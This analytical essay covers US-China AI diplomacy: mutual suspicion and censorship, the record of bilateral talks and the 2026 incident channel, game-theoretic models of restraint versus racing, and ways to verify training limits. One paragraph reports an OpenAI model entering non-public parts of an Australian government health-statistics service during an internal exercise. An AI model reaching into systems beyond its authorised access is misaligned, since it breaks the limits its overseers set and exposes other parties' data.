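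Cai therefore fears much the same thing as Li, but states terms on which China could accept the invitation that Li treats as a trap. This matters to American negotiators because they could meet Cai's terms by writing the tests jointly, but no offer would satisfy someone who thinks every American proposal hides its real purpose.

In an unusual concession, Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that military competition in AI is worse than a security dilemma because "neither side is motivated merely by a desire to preserve the status quo". Each wants to use the technology to shift things in its favour. That undercuts the official claim that China only reacts to American pressure. It also undercuts the hope that better communication would be enough, since some conflict would remain even if the two governments understood each other perfectly.

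### What can published opinion reveal?

The Chinese government censors parts of this debate. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, reports that the government has removed articles in which writers urged it to allow foreign AI tools and asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". Chinese analysts therefore risk little by accusing the United States of seeking hegemony, but they could end their careers by arguing that Beijing seeks dominance.

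This makes hawkish articles weak evidence of what their authors privately believe, and makes criticism of Beijing more informative. Xiao's complaint about the missing agenda was mild, but it was riskier for her than another attack on Washington would have been. She was writing in English, though, and a sceptical American can wonder whether conciliatory articles are meant for foreign readers and articles like Li's for readers at home. The division isn't that neat, since the Global Times publishes its accusations in English and Cai spoke to a Chinese news site.

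AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) shows how self-censorship can affect Chinese commentary on AI. Its author, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western texts, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. About 85% described a text without taking a position on it. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four texts.

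Articles on Amodei's essay left out the rivalry most often, with only 18% mentioning it. A financial news service translated nearly all of the essay but omitted the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The author thinks editors probably made these cuts themselves, without instructions from the state. Many Chinese readers could therefore have seen Amodei as a thoughtful scientist worried about AI in January, and as a man trying to keep China down in September. The essay's warm reception in January is good evidence that Chinese readers were interested in AI risk, but not that they trusted his intentions.

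Opinion polls about AI are weak evidence of how Chinese people read American intentions, because their questions are about the technology. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. People often quote these figures in discussions of the rivalry, but a Chinese respondent could love AI and think the Americans want to deny it to China, and an American who fears AI could still want to build it first. *China's Last Bus* also warns that optimism and fear can look identical in people who lived through China's mass layoffs of the 1990s, since someone who thinks that only those who adopt AI will keep their jobs may sound enthusiastic about it.

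### Two suspicions compared

Hawks in both countries tend to explain their own side's actions by its circumstances and the rival's by its character. Kahneman and Renshon described this attribution error.

| What happened | Explanation at home | Explanation by the rival's hawks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington restricted chips | China might use them for weapons or repression | America cannot tolerate an equal |
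| American laboratories kept building stronger AI | China would not stop if they did | They want dominance and will invent a reason |
| Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips | Washington is an unreliable supplier | China wanted independence all along |
| Chinese companies gave away their models | Openness helps everyone | China wants the world to depend on it |

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, doubts the American explanation in the second row. She notes that leaders of American labs often name China as the reason they can't stop, though they seem to face the strongest pressure from one another. The Chinese containment reading similarly attributes China's drive for self-reliance entirely to American controls, although Beijing was funding its own chip industry years before those controls.

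Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the Global Times that Americans assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others". This describes some American reasoning well. Aschenbrenner, for example, assumes China will want the same lead in superintelligence that he wants for the United States. But Zhou attributes the assumption to a "classic American mindset", just as American hawks explain the Chinese Communist Party's behaviour by its character.

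Both governments also treat their own security worries as real and the other's as excuses. A few months before Chinese ministries accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, China's industry ministry had warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' locations and identities abroad without consent. Each government's security warnings might be sincere, and might also help its domestic companies.

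Censorship leads Chinese and American analysts to make different mistakes. Chinese analysts can read Americans' public arguments, and Cai uses them well to explain why Nvidia wants to sell chips while Anthropic wants to restrict them, and why the Treasury and the Pentagon have different priorities. American analysts see much less of the disagreement in Beijing, so they can more easily mistake a divided government for one with a single plan.

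### Where Chinese suspicion has a documented basis

Americans have said repeatedly that they want the United States to stay ahead, so Chinese hawks don't have to infer it. The Trump administration named global dominance as its goal in the AI Action Plan. Jake Sullivan and Howard Lutnick were just as open about wanting an American advantage in chips. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which China stays level and authoritarian governments lead in AI. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the paper as dogmatic, but a Chinese official reading Anthropic's paper would learn that a leading American company regards even parity as a defeat.

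These texts strongly support the claim that many powerful Americans want a lasting lead, but they don't show that Washington wants to stop China's development in general. Lutnick, for example, wanted to sell China chips. Researchers at the Fudan center saw approvals of such sales as "a compromise" between keeping the Chinese market and limiting China's computing power, and denied that American policy had softened. The new restrictions in November were consistent with that judgement.

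American hawks make a similar leap when they treat China's 2017 plan as proof that the country wants to dominate others. The American statements are more explicit than the plan, but Americans argue openly about them, and Sullivan has left office.

Future American policy could show more clearly than further speeches whether Washington is pursuing security or containment. If it excluded Chinese open-weight models even from harmless uses on American-controlled computers, containment would explain the decision better than security. If it let Chinese scientists help write the safety tests and loosened some chip controls as China passed inspections, those choices would be hard to explain as containment.

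## What does the record of US-China AI talks say about cooperation?

In two and a half years of talks about AI, the American and Chinese governments have agreed on a few principles and some ways of communicating, but not on any limit to how capable either country's AI may become. Hawks think the Chinese government likes talking but gives nothing up, while doves think the two rivals are starting with the easy subjects, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

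### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

Hawks could say that Beijing used a safety meeting to complain about chip controls. Doves could answer that both delegations brought complaints, and that a first meeting 19 months after the controls began was unlikely to achieve much. The meeting lasted one day and was inconclusive, so it is weak evidence for either view.

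In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Hawks note that Beijing gave up nothing by making the promise, that nobody can verify that it is being kept, and that China was expanding its nuclear arsenal at the time. Doves value the promise as the first time the two presidents had ruled out a particular use of AI.

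The statement covers only the final decision, so a president could honor it and still rely on software that wrongly reports incoming missiles. Neither government has published a procedure for carrying out the promise or extended it to early warning and military advice.

### China's plan for global rules

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in the city. On the same day, China published a 13-point action plan for global AI governance. The plan covers shared infrastructure, open-source software, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries, and it gives the United Nations a large role. Three days earlier, the White House had published a plan for winning the AI race.

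Hawks think Beijing wants to use an organisation based in China to spread Chinese standards and products. Doves point out that a government planning to dominate AI alone would have little reason to promise to share it. The plan is consistent with China seeking either influence or safety, because it sets no limit on training and gives nobody the right to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

The proposal does show that the two countries disagree about where to make the rules. In September 2025, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later, the Chinese foreign ministry offered to continue the bilateral dialogue but still wanted the UN at the centre, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026) ("China to keep communicating with the US through AI dialogue"). China can expect many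 friendly votes at the UN, but it faces the country with the stronger models in a bilateral meeting.

The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes Bessent in May 2026 as wanting to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI rules and then "roll those out to the world". He also doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead. Hawks can cite his remarks as proof that an American lead makes Beijing willing to talk, though a Chinese official could cite them as proof that Washington wants talks so it can write the rules alone.

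### The Beijing summit of May 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), mentions 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm sales and the reopening of China's market to American beef, but not AI. The two leaders issued no joint statement and signed no agreements, as Salát notes in *Much Ado About Nothing*, so no shared text establishes what they promised.

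The summit's main new institutions were boards for trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the trade board handles only "non-sensitive goods", which seems to leave out AI and advanced chips. It calls the boards "a management device" rather than a settlement. The Heritage Foundation's more hawkish *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that the next task was to test China's commitments. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance was more hopeful and thought the meeting had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework".

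The most useful evidence from May concerns Beijing's motives. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor reports fears in China that American companies will build powerful hacking tools and deny China access, leaving its telecoms and logistics networks exposed. That would give Beijing a self-interested reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication. The same contributor expects China to speed up work on its own AI agents anyway, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. China could therefore offer to talk about safety while still trying to catch up.

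### The September agreement

The two governments' trade negotiators prepared the next step. On September 20, 2026, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during economic talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Less than a week later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported.

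Bessent and He, the trade negotiators now handling AI, have direct access to their presidents, unlike the officials in Geneva. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt the safety talks too.

The American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to "artificial intelligence". This makes no practical difference as long as everyone accepts Trump's use of "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But a later administration could adopt researchers' stricter definition and conclude that the agreement doesn't cover an ordinary AI agent that attacked a hospital.

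The governments have also left the incident channel largely undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

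An incident disclosed by OpenAI shows the difficulty. In June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise. The incident involved an American model and an Australian system, so Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing. But China would want to know that American models could do this by accident, since the next system they enter might be Chinese.

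On the hawkish reading of September, Beijing gained the status of Washington's partner in managing AI in return for an undefined promise. On the dovish reading, it was an advance on Geneva, because the governments agreed to create something officials could use in an emergency. Xi had also asked for more. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted new curbs. Hawks can fairly answer that Xi risked little by asking for curbs Trump was sure to refuse.

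### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the new dialogue. The public trail runs as follows:

- **September 26:** Both governments say that the next exchange will take place in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it the "next round", as if an earlier conversation had been the first.
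- **October 8:** A reporter asks when the first meeting will be and whether senior officials will attend. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning refers the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) ("When will the China-US AI dialogue first meet? The foreign ministry responds").
- **October 23:** The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that the governments are discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit.
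- **November 10:** Bessent says that the Shenzhen meeting will "advance" the dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, carries a headline that sounds like news of a session but only reports his speech.
- **November 17:** EconoTimes finds that the governments have still not announced a separate date.
- **November 24:** Abiri's commentary for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), still describes the next exchange as scheduled for November.

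Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If the conversation counts, its main result was the understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The detailed public account comes from Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Caixin's headline on the meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is a more general and older statement.

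In describing the understanding, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, and then that no "major" military operation should start without a human involved. The second version is much looser, since an officer could order an attack and let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Neither version would stop the armies from buying the systems they already want, and no outsider could tell from a drone's flight whether a person had approved its target.

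Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same contrast between the leaders as in September. Doves can take some comfort that the meeting went ahead three days after Washington announced new chip restrictions. Ng reported that the leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A date for the dialogue and a named office at each end of the incident channel would be modest results, but they would show that officials had done some work since September.

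### The hawkish case from China's past conduct

Hawks think Beijing can benefit from talks that achieve nothing. Negotiations might lead Washington to delay new restrictions, and discussions of how to test models might reveal to Chinese officials what American laboratories know. Each summit also makes China look like America's equal.

Hawks can cite earlier Chinese commitments as reasons for doubt. In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support the hacking of companies for commercial gain. Chinese intrusions fell for a time, though the decline seems to have begun before the deal. By late 2018, American officials said that China was breaking the agreement, and prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. During the same 2015 visit, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the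 South China Sea, but China later put missiles there. In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy large amounts of American goods and services over two years, but it bought less than 60% of what it had promised.

China's conduct in emergencies is even more relevant to the incident channel. Its officials concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing also cuts off talks to punish Washington. It cancelled several military channels after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and suspended arms-control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

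This is a good reason to think the incident channel might fail when the two countries most need it, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing is using AI talks to buy time. The talks have not stopped Washington from adding restrictions, such as the new chip rule. The United States has also abandoned agreements, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, to which China was a party. A Chinese hawk could use that record to argue that American promises last only until the next election.

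China's record under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is more encouraging. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. Air monitors in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell. The offenders were factories, and foreigners could detect their emissions without Beijing's permission. Companies also do most AI training, so an AI agreement would need some similar way to detect violations from abroad.

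### The dovish case from self-interest

Doves argue that some deals would hold even if Beijing were untrustworthy, because breaking them would bring it no benefit. China gains nothing if the United States mistakes a malfunctioning Chinese AI agent for an attack and retaliates, or if terrorists use an American model to make a virus. Chinese advocates of cooperation, such as Xiao Qian, make much the same argument about China's interests.

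During the Cold War, for example, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while each was building weapons to destroy the other. After the Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments took only five months to write a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They agreed quickly because radiation had crossed their borders and they wanted a warning next time.

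Shared fear is a limited basis for cooperation, though, because it can also be a reason to build AI first. Sending an alert is also embarrassing, because it reveals to a rival that a laboratory has lost control of something. Self-interest gives both governments a much stronger reason to want warnings than to send them. A government would send one mainly because it feared retaliation, so the channel is most likely to work for incidents that the victim would discover anyway.

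### A small game

Game theory helps separate distrust from a more basic disagreement. In a game with invented payoffs, each country either restrains its AI development or races. Each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. A country that shows restraint while the other races gets 0. The disputed payoff is the one for racing alone.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 or 5 |
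| **US races** | US 3 or 5, China 0 | 2 each |

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to Washington, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2, and restraint alone 0. If Washington thinks China will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds. If Washington is 80% sure that China will restrain itself, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If it is only 50% sure, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5.

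If racing alone is instead worth 5, the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every possible *p*. Even if Washington were certain that China would hold back, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back too.

A hawk who expects a lead to be decisive will choose a number like 5. A dove who expects the follower to catch up within months, or the winner to lose control of what it built, will choose a number like 3. The two could agree that China is 80% likely to keep its word and still recommend opposite policies. The hawk's recommendation does not depend on distrust, so more evidence about Beijing's honesty would not change it.

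The first version is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. The second is a prisoner's dilemma, the structure named in the title of RAND's 2025 paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Diplomats can solve a trust dilemma through reassurance, but that isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement has to change the payoffs, for example so that a country that cheats will probably gain nothing.

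Fear of losing control also changes the game. Suppose a mutual race would probably end in disaster and pays −2, while racing alone still pays 5. Restraint is now best when the other side is *less* than two-thirds likely to restrain itself, because a mutual race is worse than losing. This is the game of chicken, in which the government that seems more reckless has the advantage. If a country racing alone would be just as likely to lose control, racing alone also pays −2, and restraint is best whatever the rival does. People who want a halt to superintelligence usually believe something like this.

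Repeated play can also make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5, that the two sides play the game many times, and that one act of cheating ends all later restraint. A side that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so cheating leaves it worse off on average if the chance of another round is above one in three. But there would be no later rounds after one side gained a decisive strategic advantage, so hawks who expect that outcome find little reassurance in this argument.

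#### What detection would change

Inspections can achieve something similar in a single round. The table assumes that there are no false alarms and that each country has some chance of catching the other early enough to start racing too, in which case both end up with 2. It shows how confident a government would need to be in the other side before restraint became its best choice.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | If racing alone pays 3 | If racing alone pays 5 |
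|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | No level is enough |
| One in three | 50% | 100% |
| One in two | 40% | 67% |
| Four in five | 18% | 22% |

The hawk and the dove cannot agree on a policy if violations go undetected. When the chance of detection is 80%, they need almost the same modest level of trust, even though they still disagree about what a lead is worth. Good verification could therefore make a deal acceptable to both camps without settling their argument about China. But it has to work quickly, because if a lead of a few weeks were decisive, inspectors who visited twice a year would rarely catch a violation in time.

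### Which deals need little trust?

The amount of checking that a deal needs depends mostly on what a country could gain by breaking it.

| Deal | Gain from cheating | What the other side must check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about AI incidents | Usually small | Whether anyone answers, and whether the explanation is true |
| Human control of nuclear use | Almost none | Very little |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Faster decisions in battle | How weapons make decisions, which is very hard to see |
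| Testing before release | A few weeks or months | Test results and the finished model |
| Limits on training | A lead, possibly a decisive one | Chips, data centres and what they are computing |

A nuclear promise needs little trust because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war on its own. Incident alerts need a little more, because a government could launch a cyberattack and then use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent. The receiver would want technical evidence as well as an apology. The two governments can at least test the channel. Washington and Moscow sent test messages over their hotline every hour, and a monthly test between Washington and Beijing would quickly show whether the other side answers.

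Information about testing is harder to share safely, because anyone who reads a method for testing whether a model can help build a bioweapon also learns which abilities matter. In his New York speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong.

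The US and China can already partly check each other's pre-release testing, but the US can check more. Americans can download China's open-weight models and test them without permission, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese researchers can only query closed American models through services that often exclude Chinese users. Washington would therefore have to grant more new access than Beijing, at least while Chinese companies keep releasing the weights of their best models. Neither country can examine a model that the other has trained and kept secret.

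### What could inspectors check about training?

Limits on training would need the most verification, and some of it is possible today. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling systems and power lines, so satellites can usually find it. Few companies make advanced chips, which helps inspectors estimate how many exist. Smuggling and China's growing production make those estimates less reliable each year.

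Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which works roughly as follows:

1. Chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training.
2. The developer gives inspectors a full account of the training run.
3. Inspectors repeat small parts of the run and check that the results match the saved records.
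4. They visit a sample of chips to make sure that none is missing or hiding other work.

The method could reveal a forbidden training run without publishing the model. But it relies on chips that neither government can tamper with, and each would suspect the other of hiding something in them. China has already questioned Nvidia about suspected tracking features. In a 2025 paper on verifying AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed using several independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that the system would still work if one failed. They wrote that many of the technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Whistleblowers would be a much weaker safeguard in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret project could go to prison for espionage.

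Newer training methods have made verification harder. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt millions of tasks and rewarding good results. Much of that computing looks like serving customers, so an inspector who saw only electricity use or network traffic could confuse the two. AI agents doing research on the next model are even harder to distinguish from agents working for customers.

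A realistic agreement in 2026 could therefore cover the location of very large data centres and the number of chips in them, with inspectors from both countries checking compliance. This would make a large project harder to hide, though it would not prove that nobody was training a forbidden model. Letting the inspectors in would also be evidence of good faith, because a government that planned to cheat would be less willing to accept them.
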